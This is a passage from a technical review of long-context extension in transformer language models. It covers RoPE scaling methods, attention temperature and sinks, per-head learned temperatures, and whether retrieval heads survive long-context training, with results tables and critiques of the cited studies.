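Some heads need no correction. Suppose a head gathers information from a whole document, and one token in ten has a logit 2 above the rest. These tokens get 45 per cent of the attention at any length, because their number grows with the input. YaRN's multiplier raises their share to 81 per cent, so a head that was taking a broad average now takes little information from the other nine tenths of the text.

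Peng and colleagues justified a single constant by observing that changing the temperature affected perplexity similarly across texts and token positions. But perplexity measures the whole model, so a constant that suits the model on average could still be too strong for some heads and too weak for others.

There is good evidence that some sharpening helps, even when unfamiliar angles are not the problem. Wertheimer and colleagues trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on 4,096 tokens with a modified RoPE. It rotates only half of each head's dimensions, and all of those complete at least two turns within the training length, so longer inputs should not produce new angles. They tested the models with and without YaRN's temperature on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic retrieval and counting tasks.

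| Model and input length | Without sharpening | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 8,192 tokens | 29.7 | 35.6 |
| 1 billion parameters, 16,384 tokens | 14.3 | 30.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, 8,192 tokens | 37.5 | 43.4 |
| 3 billion parameters, 16,384 tokens | 22.0 | 42.0 |

Scores at 16,384 tokens roughly doubled, although the logits grew by a factor of only 1.3. The exact strength of the scaling hardly mattered, as the smaller model's average at 16,384 tokens changed by less than two points when Wertheimer and colleagues varied the exponent in the formula from 1.5 to 3 instead of using 2.

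### Attention patterns and entropy in Llama 2

In *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of attention under different scaling rules. They mainly studied Llama 2 7B and found similar results for Llama 2 13B and the smaller MiniMA-2-3B. They used PI and YaRN with a scaling factor of 16, and represented NTK-aware scaling with a RoPE base of 1,000,000.

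On mathematical papers, perplexity stayed low up to about 62,000 tokens with PI and YaRN and up to 128,000 with the larger base. The settings probably explain this difference. A factor of 16 extends a 4,096-token window to 65,536 tokens, while a base of 1,000,000 keeps the slow pairs within their trained arcs up to about 112,000.

Zhong and colleagues then plotted how attention was distributed over positions in ten sequences, at 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. With unmodified RoPE, the pattern at 8,192 tokens fluctuated and no longer resembled the one at 2,048. All three scaling rules restored the original pattern.

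They also measured differences between average attention distributions using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The published values go up to 2.57, but this measure normally cannot exceed 1, so only their order is informative:

| Input length | Compared with | Closest to furthest |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | Unmodified Llama 2 | YaRN, NTK-aware, PI |
| 8,192 tokens | Llama 3, trained on longer inputs | NTK-aware, YaRN, PI, unmodified RoPE |

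YaRN and NTK-aware scaling gave nearly the same results at both lengths. At 2,048 tokens they barely differed from the original model, while PI differed much more. This is expected from the distance profiles, since PI stretches every head's profile even on short inputs. The comparison at 8,192 tokens is harder to interpret, because Llama 3 is a separately trained model with a different tokenizer and may distribute its attention differently for other reasons.

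The paper is unclear about whether the scaled models were fine-tuned before these measurements. Its introduction describes fine-tuning at the original length, but a later experiment seems to start from a model with NTK-aware scaling that had not been trained further. If the models were fine-tuned, changed weights may account for some of the restored pattern. The divergences also describe averages, so two heads could change in opposite directions without affecting them, and the divergences therefore don't establish that individual heads kept their roles.

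To find out why retrieval fails, Zhong and colleagues planted a sentence at different depths in texts of different lengths and recorded the attention entropy as the model answered. For a single query, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_n \alpha_n \ln \alpha_n$$

The entropy of a head's attention is zero when one token gets all of the attention and $\ln N$ when all $N$ tokens get equal shares. This maximum rises with length, so high entropy and retrieval failures could occur together because both are more common in long texts. However, failures also tended to have higher entropy than successes at the same length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the link. The diffuse attention may still be a result of the failure, since heads that find no match may spread their attention more widely.

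Zhong and colleagues also trained the model with NTK-aware scaling on sequences of either 4,000 or 32,000 tokens, using the same total number of tokens. Entropy barely changed after training on the short sequences but fell considerably after training on the long ones, to below 5 in most cases at about 64,000 tokens. The model trained on long sequences also found the planted sentence much more often. Sequence length therefore mattered more than additional training. Long sequences train heads to ignore many irrelevant tokens, but they also contain more long-range dependencies and larger distances between tokens, so reduced dilution may not be the only reason for the improvement.

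### Attention sinks in extended models

Dilution also weakens attention sinks, the tokens that take up most of a head's attention when no other token matches its query. As the table of leads shows, a sink whose logit is 12 above all the others gets 98 per cent of the attention among 4,096 tokens but only 55 per cent among 131,072. A head that used to contribute almost nothing would then contribute an average over thousands of unrelated tokens.

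Unfamiliar rotation angles can also weaken attention sinks. Wertheimer and colleagues measured the sink's share of attention in Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 8,000 tokens. The share fluctuated around a stable level within that length, then fell sharply toward zero as the input grew. When they calculated the share from the same queries and keys before rotation, it stayed roughly constant. Both calculations include the same number of tokens, so rotation seems to explain most of the drop, and dilution less of it.

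PI and YaRN should prevent this kind of collapse, because they keep the slow pairs within the angles seen in training. Wertheimer and colleagues argue that this keeps queries and keys apart, so heads still attend to the sink by default. Their 1-billion-parameter model with ordinary RoPE scored almost zero on RULER at 8,192 tokens, twice its training length, but 35.6 with YaRN. The improvement is consistent with a working sink, but YaRN's many other effects could also explain it.

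*Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) examined attention sinks in 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on the same 140 billion tokens, raised its RoPE base, and continued training on 10 billion tokens of long text. The models differed only in architectural details, yet their scores on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens. The researchers measured attention on 100 long documents, counting the first 100 visible tokens as the sink.

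Models with stronger sinks tended to score better after extension, and sink strength alone explained 38 per cent of the variance in scores. Higher attention entropy was also associated with better scores. This seems to contradict Zhong and colleagues, but they compared successful and failed retrievals within one model, whereas Bertsch and colleagues compared different models reading ordinary documents, where many heads may not need to focus on one token. A model can spread its attention widely most of the time and still concentrate it when a question requires that.

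The correlation with sinks may also have a common cause. Sink strength and entropy both depended heavily on QK norm, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size to stabilize training. Models with QK norm had weaker sinks and lower entropy. Replacing Olmo 3's normalization, which includes QK norm, with Llama 3's arrangement raised the HELMET score by 6 points.

One possible reason is that applying QK norm separately to each head would make it harder to produce the short keys that Wertheimer and colleagues found in sinks. QK norm also limits how far any logit can rise above the rest. Neither group tested this explanation.

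Bertsch and colleagues identified four architectural choices that harm context extension: QK norm, sharing keys and values between heads, restricting some layers to nearby tokens, and pretraining on 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192. The number of these choices in a model explained 67 per cent of the variance, making it a better predictor of successful extension than sink strength. Attention to planted sentences was less informative. While the models read the input, it correlated only slightly with benchmark scores. While they answered, the heads' retrieval scores were so low in every model that they differed little between models. The models may have been too weak for the test to identify retrieval heads reliably.

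### A separate temperature for each head

If heads need different amounts of sharpening, a developer can let training choose the amount for each one. AdaRoPE, the method that Wang, Zheng and colleagues developed, gives each head its own rotation speeds and temperature. It multiplies the logits of head $h$ at input length $L$ by

$$\lambda_h(L) = \frac{(\ln(1 + x))^{\gamma_h}}{\tau_h}, \qquad x = \max\big(1,\ L/L_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

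Here $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the original window length, $\tau_h$ sets the overall sharpness, and $\gamma_h$ sets how quickly sharpness grows beyond the original window. In a model trained from scratch with AdaRoPE, one head learned a $\gamma_h$ of 0.371, which multiplies its logits by a further 1.53 when the input is eight times the original window length. Another head learned 0.019, which multiplies its logits by only 1.02 at the same input length.

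To compare heads, Wang, Zheng and colleagues use effective attention length, the approximate number of tokens that share a head's attention:

$$\mathcal{E}_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_n \alpha_n^2}$$

A head's effective length equals 1 if a single token gets all of the attention and $N$ if all $N$ tokens get equal shares. If the matching token's score before softmax is 8 higher than every other token's, the effective length rises from 5.6 among 4,096 tokens to about 2,000 among 131,072. In Llama 3 8B, one head in the first layer has an effective length of a few hundred tokens, which grows roughly in proportion to the input, while a head in layer 29 stays between 1 and 2. The researchers proved that idealized heads need a low, constant effective length for retrieval and one that grows with the input to gather information from the whole context.

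They extended two models from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by training only the speeds and temperatures on 100 book samples, starting from YaRN's values. The table shows average scores on RULER.

| Model and method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 82.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B, YaRN | 75.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, AdaRoPE | 82.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 51.9 |
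| SmolLM2-1.7B, original | 48.5 | – | – | – |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, YaRN | 24.7 | 18.4 | 14.6 | 11.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, learned temperatures only | 27.9 | 20.4 | 15.3 | 13.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, learned speeds only | 18.3 | 16.5 | 18.3 | 10.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, AdaRoPE | 30.1 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 15.8 |

In SmolLM2, learned temperatures improved on YaRN at every length, even with YaRN's rotation speeds. Learned speeds with YaRN's temperature helped only at 32,000 tokens. The temperature result supports the idea that one constant does not suit every head. But the comparison did not include a single learned temperature shared by all heads, so part of the gain may come from fitting the temperature to the model instead of using Peng and colleagues' formula. The researchers did include this kind of control for rotation speeds, and one learned set shared by all heads did worse than AdaRoPE at every length.

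The gap between AdaRoPE and YaRN narrowed when Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained small additions to the weights on 600 million tokens of long text. At 64,000 tokens, Llama 3 8B scored 69.1 with AdaRoPE and 61.6 with YaRN. Changes to the weights can apparently make up for much of the mismatch between a uniform rule and individual heads, though not all of it in this test.

The head-level measurements come from a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M. After AdaRoPE, short effective lengths stayed close to their original values, while long ones increased. YaRN did not achieve both results, with or without its temperature. One version preserved the short-range heads but did not lengthen the long-range ones enough, and the other did better on the long-range heads but distorted many short-range ones.

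The paper's text and its figure caption contradict each other about which version produced which result. According to the text, YaRN with its temperature preserved the short-range heads and fell short on the long-range ones. The text's account is more plausible, because sharpening a fixed set of logits always reduces the effective length. The comparison also assumes that long-range heads should widen their attention as the input grows, which may not be true of all of them.

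Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested how much each head mattered by resetting its learned speeds and temperature to their starting values, one head at a time, and measuring the increase in loss on long text. Most resets made almost no difference, but a few heads had a much larger effect, including the one with the highest retrieval score. Resetting only the speeds or only the temperature gave a similar pattern, and resetting only the speeds increased the loss most in that same head.

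Even the most influential head accounted for only a modest part of AdaRoPE's advantage over YaRN. The researchers conclude that the gain comes from coordinated changes in many heads. Resetting heads one at a time can also underestimate their importance if other heads perform the same function, as in Bayram's test on a single retrieval head. Resetting groups of heads would show whether many heads each contribute a little, or a few contribute a lot but can substitute for one another.

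## Whether the same heads retrieve after long-context training

Wu and colleagues concluded that training on long documents does not move retrieval to different heads. They call retrieval heads intrinsic, meaning that these heads form during pretraining on short inputs and the extended model keeps using them.

This conclusion combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Identity: the heads with the highest retrieval scores in the original model also have the highest scores in the extended model.
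- Function: those heads still read the same kind of token and pass on the same kind of information.
- Strength: they retrieve as well at the new lengths as they did at the old ones.

The ranking of heads by retrieval can stay the same after extension even if the model retrieves much less reliably. This would happen if every head found the right token half as often.

### Llama 2 7B before and after extension

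The most direct test compares Llama 2 7B, which has a window of 4,096 tokens, with an extended version, Llama-2-7B-80K. Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) made the extended version by raising the RoPE base and training on 5 billion tokens in sequences of 80,000, as described in *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*. They hypothesized that models acquire most of their ability to use information anywhere in a long input during ordinary pretraining, and that a little training on long text unlocks it. If so, the heads responsible should already exist in the original model.

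In all the models they studied, Wu and colleagues found that only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1 on the planted-sentence test, while 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. To compare two models, they correlated the scores of heads with the same layer and head number, pairing, for example, head 19 of layer 16 in one model with its counterpart in the other.

| Original model | Variant | Main change | Correlation of retrieval scores |
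|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama-2-7B-80K | Longer context window | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | Qwen1.5 14B Chat | Training for conversation | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Conversion to a model that uses only some of its weights for each token | 0.91 |

Correlations between models from different families ranged from −0.02 to 0.04, which Wu and colleagues attribute to differences in pretraining. But heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so even two models with identical training would probably correlate weakly if they started from different random weights. The low values are more useful as a baseline for unrelated models, and 0.84 is far above that baseline.

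A few strong heads largely determine these correlations. The code released with the study, *Retrieval Head* (nightdessert, 2024), lists the ten highest scores in Llama-2-7B-80K, which range from 0.40 to 0.94. About 70 per cent of the model's heads never retrieved anything. If the strongest heads remain the strongest, the correlation will be high even if the scores of many heads near 0.1 change. This assumes that the correlations are Pearson coefficients, as the 2024 preprint describes them, but the published version calls them both Spearman and Pearson.

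A Pearson coefficient stays the same if every score in one model shrinks by the same factor. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the same heads remained the main retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B, but it doesn't show whether they became stronger or weaker.

Wu and colleagues also studied Yi-6B and Yi-6B-200K, from the Chinese company 01.AI. *Yi* (Young, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports pretraining on 3.1 trillion tokens and extending the window with only 5 billion more, based on the same hypothesis as Fu and colleagues. According to *CNNSum* (2024), a study of how well models summarize Chinese novels, the RoPE base rose from 5 million to 10 million. Doubling the base slows each frequency pair by at most a factor of two, while the window grew almost fiftyfold, so most of the adaptation probably had to come from changes to the weights. Yi-6B would therefore be a good test of whether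 training alone moves retrieval to other heads, but the published correlations do not include it.

### Which input lengths the comparison used

The original Llama 2 7B cannot read most of the inputs that Wu and colleagues describe. Their 20 test lengths run up to 50,000 tokens, and they mention no shorter range for this model. The code's instructions also use 50,000 tokens as the upper limit. They list 5,000 as a faster option for users with less computing power, but include no separate setting for models with short windows.

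If the 20 lengths were evenly spaced, only two of them, at 1,000 and about 3,600 tokens, would fit in a 4,096-token window. Beyond the window, the unmodified model produces mostly nonsense, so its heads would score close to zero there. A head that copied every token correctly at the two short lengths and none at the other 18 would average 0.1, which just reaches the threshold. The unmodified model would therefore have almost no retrieval heads by this definition.

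This is hard to reconcile with the finding that retrieval heads exist in models trained only on short inputs. Wu and colleagues may have tested the original model on shorter texts or rescaled its RoPE, but they don't report doing either.

Without rescaling, the original model's scores must come almost entirely from short inputs, whatever range of lengths the test covered. The extended model's scores come mostly from inputs longer than 4,096 tokens. This difference in length makes the correlation of 0.84 more impressive in one respect, because the heads that retrieve at short range in the original model are largely the ones that retrieve at long range in the extended model. But the comparison changes both the input length and the weights. Scoring the extended model on short inputs alone would show how much of the remaining difference comes from training.

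### Ablations in models with long windows

Wu and colleagues tested how well Llama-2-7B-80K, Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral 8x7B retrieved planted sentences when some attention heads were masked. In Llama-2-7B-80K, masking the 20 highest-scoring heads, about 2 per cent of the total, reduced accuracy to 63.6 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent when 20 random heads were masked.

Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on more realistic questions. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B Instruct, which has a window of 32,000 tokens, on questions about recent news articles. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 9.2 points when they masked 50 retrieval heads and by 23.1 points when they masked 100. Masking random heads made little difference.

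All of these ablations used models that already had long windows. They show that the extended Llama 2 relies on its highest-scoring heads, but not that the original model relied on the same heads for the same purpose. A direct test would be to choose heads by their scores in the original model, mask them in both models, and check whether retrieval fails in each. Wu and colleagues did not report this test.

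### Hunyuan-A13B over 200 billion tokens

In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed heads through a much longer extension. They used Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. They raised its RoPE base from 500,000 to 2 million and trained it on 200 billion tokens to extend the window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Documents longer than 32,000 tokens made up three quarters of the training data.

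Liang and colleagues scored every head at each checkpoint on samples from LongBio, a long-context benchmark. They included the correct answer in the input and recorded where each head attended at each answer token. A head could therefore score even when the model would have answered wrongly, which avoids one of the problems with testing the original Llama 2.

They then compared the 30 highest-scoring heads at successive checkpoints. The last column of the table below gives the minimum number of the original 30 that could still be in the top 30.

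| Training tokens (billions) | Top-30 heads shared by the two checkpoints | Rank correlation of heads | Minimum remaining from the original 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 24 | 0.73 | 24 |
| 20 to 50 | 29 | 0.92 | 23 |
| 50 to 100 | 28 | 0.92 | 21 |
| 100 to 150 | 28 | 0.88 | 19 |
| 150 to 200 | 28 | 0.89 | 17 |

The minimum follows from adding up the departures. If $T_0$ and $T_{200}$ are the top 30 heads at the start and end, and $o_i$ is the number shared across interval $i$, then

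$$|T_0 \cap T_{200}| \ \ge\ 30 - \sum_i (30 - o_i) = 30 - (6 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 17$$

The true number could be anywhere from 17 to 30. It is 17 only if every head that drops out belongs to the original group and none returns. Heads ranked near thirtieth probably drop out and return as their scores fluctuate, so the true number is likely higher than 17.

The model has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so two random selections of 30 would share fewer than one on average. Even 17 shared heads would therefore be strong evidence of continuity. Liang and colleagues' figure of more than 93 per cent overlap is for neighbouring checkpoints after the first 20 billion tokens, and does not mean that 93 per cent of the original heads remained at the end.

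The rank correlations guarantee even less. A correlation can be treated as the cosine of the angle between two rankings, and the five angles add up to about 144 degrees, so the first and last rankings could in principle have a correlation as low as −0.81. That would require the rankings to drift steadily in one direction, which is very unlikely, but only a direct comparison of the first and last checkpoints could rule it out.

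### The first 20 billion tokens

Nearly half of the 13 replacements happened in the first 20 billion tokens. This interval contains four times as much training as the extension of Llama-2-7B-80K, and it also includes the switch to the new RoPE base. The slower rotation speeds from the new base might have moved some heads up the ranking immediately, or training might have strengthened heads that were previously just outside the top 30.

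Two measurements would help separate these causes. Scoring the original weights with a base of 2 million, before any training, would show the immediate effect of the new rotation speeds. Training with the base left at 500,000 would show the effect of the long documents alone. Liang and colleagues leave tests of different bases to future work. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) found that small models kept nearly all their retrieval heads when the RoPE base stayed the same throughout, which hints that training need not displace these heads.

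Hunyuan-A13B was also an easy case. The starting model could already handle 32,000 tokens, so its retrieval heads had presumably learned to find information over long distances, and the extension only doubled its window. The window of Llama-2-7B-80K, by comparison, is about 20 times as long as the original model's.

The new RoPE base, 2 million, was also larger than doubling the window required. For a head with 128 dimensions, NTK-aware scaling would raise the base to about 1 million. The larger base slows every dimension pair that did not complete a turn within the original window by a factor of at least 2.5, so these pairs stay within their original range of angles at 64,000 tokens. The stable ranking in Hunyuan-A13B may not carry over to extensions that stretch the window much further or slow these pairs less.

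### Stronger scores from a stable set of heads

The ranking of heads changed little, but Liang and colleagues found that the heads that were retrieval heads at the start had higher average scores as training continued. The number of heads above the 0.1 threshold also increased.

Training may have increased the number of retrieval heads without recruiting heads from other roles. If every score rose by half, a head that started at 0.07 would cross the threshold without changing its role. Heads that started at zero and became strong retrievers would be better evidence of recruitment, but the overlap figures do not distinguish them from heads that were already close to the top 30.

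Retrieval can keep improving after the top heads and the pass rate on an easy test seem settled. Only one of the top 30 heads changed between 20 and 50 billion tokens of training. Accuracy on the planted-sentence test was close to its maximum after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100 per cent after 50 billion. But the perplexity of the correct answer fell until about 150 billion tokens, so the model was still becoming more confident.

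Another experiment suggests that resistance to attention dilution accounts for part of the improvement. Liang and colleagues kept the distance between the planted sentence and the question fixed, at 16,000 tokens in one case, and added text before the sentence. This kept the rotation between question and answer the same but gave the model more tokens to attend to. Before long-context training, the correct answer's perplexity rose as they added text, but at later checkpoints it stayed low. They measured perplexity for the whole model, so the feed-forward layers or heads outside the retrieval group may also have contributed.

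Liang and colleagues propose using retrieval scores to monitor training because the scores rose along with benchmark results. The average score of the initial retrieval heads correlated with question-answering results on RULER (0.90) and with results on MRCR, another long-context benchmark (0.85). The correlation with LongBio results was 0.62, which was not statistically significant.

These correlations come from a handful of checkpoints in a single run. Any two quantities that improve during training will correlate in such a small sample, so the result does not show that stronger heads caused the better answers. Liang and colleagues did not mask any heads, and they list interventions on the heads as future work.

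Results for other versions of Llama 2 7B also show that an original model's heads do not determine how well the extended model retrieves. Fu and colleagues tested four versions, which other groups and they themselves had extended, on planted sentences in texts of up to 128,000 tokens:

| Extended version of Llama 2 7B | Nominal window | Average retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| LongChat v1.5 | 32,000 | 18.0 |
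| Together's version | 32,000 | 27.9 |
| LongLoRA | 100,000 | 70.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-80K | 80,000 | 88.0 |

All four models started from models with the same architecture and pretraining, so if retrieval heads are intrinsic, they should have inherited the same ones. The test went well past the windows of the two weakest models, which explains part of the gap in scores. But LongLoRA had a longer nominal window than Llama-2-7B-80K and still scored 18 points lower. Fu and colleagues did not measure the heads in these models, so the models may also differ in which heads they use.

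### What a stable ranking can miss

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) points out that a test based on literal copying captures where a head reads but not what it writes. Long-context training could change a head's value and output matrices, and therefore the information it passes on, without changing its retrieval score. The test also misses heads that help the model answer without copying the text word for word, so training could reorganize those heads without affecting the rankings of heads by retrieval score.

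Retrieval heads contribute to step-by-step reasoning as well as copying sentences. When Wu and colleagues had Mistral 7B Instruct solve arithmetic word problems step by step, masking 100 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 45.1 to 2.0 per cent, while masking 100 random heads reduced it to 21.3 per cent. The model seems to use its retrieval heads to retrieve information from the question and from its own earlier steps. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested whether the heads did this before extension.

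The ranking also depends on the task. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) extended Llama 3 8B Instruct from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by raising the RoPE base and fine-tuning only the attention heads. They compared retrieval scores across tasks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. The similarity was 0.84 between two kinds of question answering, but only 0.44 between one of them and a task of citing the right documents. Evidence from planted sentences that the ranking persists after long-context training may therefore not apply to heads that matter for other kinds of retrieval.

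Zhao and colleagues also showed that two models can use the same heads with different success. They fine-tuned several copies of the model on different data and identified the heads with positive retrieval scores in each. They then transferred the outputs of some heads from a copy fine-tuned on real multi-document questions into a weaker copy fine-tuned on an artificial lookup task. The weaker copy had an F1 score of 0.48 on real questions.

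| Heads whose outputs were transferred (71 in each case) | F1 score of the weaker copy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| Random heads | 0.50 |
| Retrieval heads found only in the stronger copy | 0.43 |
| Retrieval heads found in both copies | 0.73 |

The heads identified as retrieval heads in both copies made the largest difference, so they had not worked equally well in the two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier layers in the weaker copy may have given these heads unsuitable information.

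The pattern did not hold for another copy, where transferring the shared heads raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.51 but transferring random heads raised it to 0.70. On questions that required combining several facts, transferring shared heads sometimes made the results worse. The experiment compared extended models with each other, not with the original. Transferring heads in the same way between an original model and its extended version, on inputs short enough for both, would directly test whether the heads still have the same function.

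Average scores can also hide changes from one token to the next. In Llama-2-7B-80K, Wu and colleagues found 12 heads that copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads responded only to particular phrases. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five models. For each token a model wrote, they compared the heads retrieving it with the 20 heads that had the highest average scores. The Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, averaged between 0.18 and 0.46.

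In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the heads that were active for each token almost eliminated retrieval, while masking the same number of heads with the highest average scores did less damage. The difference is partly expected, because Lin and colleagues chose the active heads for attending to the right token at that moment. When they masked the active heads, other high-scoring heads began to retrieve but could not fully replace them.

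A model could therefore keep almost the same average ranking of heads after extension and still use different heads to retrieve a particular token. Lin and colleagues did not compare models before and after extension, and neither the correlations for Llama 2 7B nor the overlaps for Hunyuan-A13B would show such a change.

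## Which parts of the model change during long-context training

Hunyuan-A13B became better at retrieval during the long-context training that Liang and colleagues followed, although most of its leading retrieval heads stayed the same. Heads can contribute to such an improvement in three ways:

- Strengthening: a head keeps its role and performs it more reliably.
- Recruitment: a head with little or no measurable role takes one on.
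- Repurposing: a head loses one role and gains another.

None of these requires a change to the head's own weights. A head computes its queries, keys and values from vectors that the token embeddings (the model's initial vector for each token) and the earlier layers supply. If training changes those vectors, the head can behave differently.

### Training without a change to RoPE

Most extensions change RoPE and the weights together. Tokui and colleagues kept RoPE fixed by training models from scratch with a version that needs no rescaling. Their main models have 0.6 billion parameters and 24 layers. In 18 layers, each token can attend only to the last 512 tokens, and in the other six it can attend to the whole input. In those six layers, RoPE rotates 64 of each head's dimensions, with a base of 100. The slowest-rotating pair of dimensions completes a turn every 544 tokens and makes about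 seven and a half turns within 4,096 tokens, so longer inputs introduce almost no new angles.

Tokui and colleagues compared three designs with equal numbers of attention parameters. Each full-attention layer had 16 heads of 128 dimensions, 8 heads of 256, or 4 heads of 512. They trained three models of each design. Each model trained first on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144.

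Models with wider heads retrieved better after long-context training. From narrowest to widest, the three designs averaged 31.3, 35.5 and 41.2 on RULER, across 13 tasks and lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. The widest design also did best in single runs with 3 billion parameters, scoring 50.9 against 35.9 and 36.7 for the other two. In two further small designs, Tokui and colleagues varied the width of queries and keys separately from that of values. Wide queries and keys with narrow values scored 37.8, while narrow queries and keys with wide values scored 31.3. Width therefore seems to help mainly with choosing which tokens to read.

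### Retrieval heads before and after training

The original models had never seen long inputs, so their attention was likely to be too diffuse there. To compensate without changing any weights, Tokui and colleagues multiplied the logits for a query at position $p$ by

$$a(p) = \frac{\ln(4000 + p)}{\ln 4000}$$

This factor reaches about 1.5 at the end of a 262,144-token input. They then counted the full-attention heads with retrieval scores of at least 0.1, before and after long-context training. The table shows averages over three runs.

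| Dimensions per head | Full-attention heads | Retrieval heads before | Retrieval heads after | Retrieval heads in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 24 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Over all nine runs, 52 heads met the threshold before training, and 51 of them still met it afterwards. Another 14 heads met it only after training, nine of them in the narrowest design. Training on long documents alone therefore displaced almost no retrieval heads, even though the window grew 64-fold. The additional heads could have been recruited during training, but the counts don't include their earlier scores, so some may have started just below the threshold.

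### Freezing the attention weights

To find out how much of the improvement depends on the attention weights, Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-context training with $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ fixed in every layer. The embeddings, feed-forward layers and normalization, which make up 83 per cent of the parameters, remained trainable. The table shows average RULER scores.

| Dimensions per head | Original model | Original with scaled logits | Trained with attention weights frozen | Trained with no weights frozen |
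|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 17.8 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 23.5 | 31.5 | 38.9 | 41.2 |

Training with frozen attention weights added 4.0 and 7.4 points over the original model with scaled logits in the two wider designs, and nothing in the narrowest. Unfreezing the attention weights added only about 2 more points in each design. Without scaled logits, the original narrowest model scored 10 points lower, so training did help it, but no more than sharpening its attention by scaling the logits.

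A head with fixed weights can still change where it reads, because its logits also depend on its inputs:

$$s_{m,n} = \frac{x_m^\top W_Q^\top R_D W_K x_n}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $R_D$ applies the rotation for the distance $D = m - n$. If a feed-forward layer learns to write the same information into the vectors of a question and its answer, in directions that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ already read, the logit between them rises even though neither matrix has changed.

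The experiment did not fully isolate this effect. The models' version of QK norm rescales the queries and keys, then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. Tokui and colleagues deliberately left these gains trainable, so training could still sharpen attention or give some dimensions more weight. Freezing the gains as well would show how much of the improvement came from the inputs.

Training produced mostly the same retrieval heads whether or not the attention weights were frozen. Of the 65 heads that met the threshold after training with no weights frozen, 60 also met it after training with frozen attention weights. In the narrowest design, the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7 either way. But more heads above the threshold did not mean better retrieval. With frozen attention weights, that design scored no better on RULER than the original model with scaled logits,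 which had only 4 retrieval heads.

Results varied widely between runs. In the narrowest design, changes of −5.1, +7.1 and −2.0 points averaged zero, while the widest design gained 11.0, 9.4 and 1.6 points. All six runs of the two wider designs improved, which is fairly strong evidence that frozen heads can improve, but three runs per design give only a rough idea of how much width matters. Average training loss was slightly lower with frozen attention weights in all three designs, but RULER scores were lower too, so training loss was not a reliable guide to retrieval.

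### Attention entropy and token rankings

To look for an explanation, Tokui and colleagues measured attention entropy on retrieval tasks with 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, as the models produced the first three tokens of the answer. Entropy fell after training in every design, and fell further when training could update the attention weights. Their baseline here was the original models without scaled logits, so much of the drop may reflect the kind of sharpening that scaling provides.

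Sharper attention does not fully explain the advantage of wider heads. The narrowest design had the highest entropy after training, but the 256- and 512-dimension designs had similar entropies and different scores. QK norm may partly explain why attention stays more diffuse in narrow heads. With all gains at 1, a logit cannot exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 11.3 for 128 dimensions and 22.6 for 512. Among 262,144 tokens, a matching token needs a logit 12.5 above the others to get half of the attention. This limit isn't fixed, because training can raise the gains. Tokui and colleagues did not test whether QK norm causes the difference.

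They also compared how heads ranked tokens by attention before and after training, treating all tokens below 10,000th place as tied. Rankings changed more when the attention weights were trainable, but more reordering did not consistently mean better retrieval. At 64,000 tokens, the 256-dimension design reordered tokens more than the 512-dimension design but had a lower overall RULER score. This measure can also miss the change that matters most for retrieval, because a correlation over thousands of ranks hardly changes when the right token moves from tenth place to first.

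Tokui and colleagues suggest that wider heads help the embeddings and feed-forward layers adapt. As evidence, they found that models with wider heads have middle-layer vectors that spread their variation over more directions. But this difference existed before long-context training, so it could mean that these models had a better starting point rather than that their other layers adapted more effectively.

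### Training only the attention layers

The reverse experiment trains attention and freezes most of the other weights. *LongLoRA* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2023) extended Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens with PI and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains a small addition to it. The rank limits how many independent directions the addition can change. The table shows perplexity on books after extension.

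| What training changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, rank 8 | 11.44 |
| Attention weights, rank 256 | 11.98 |
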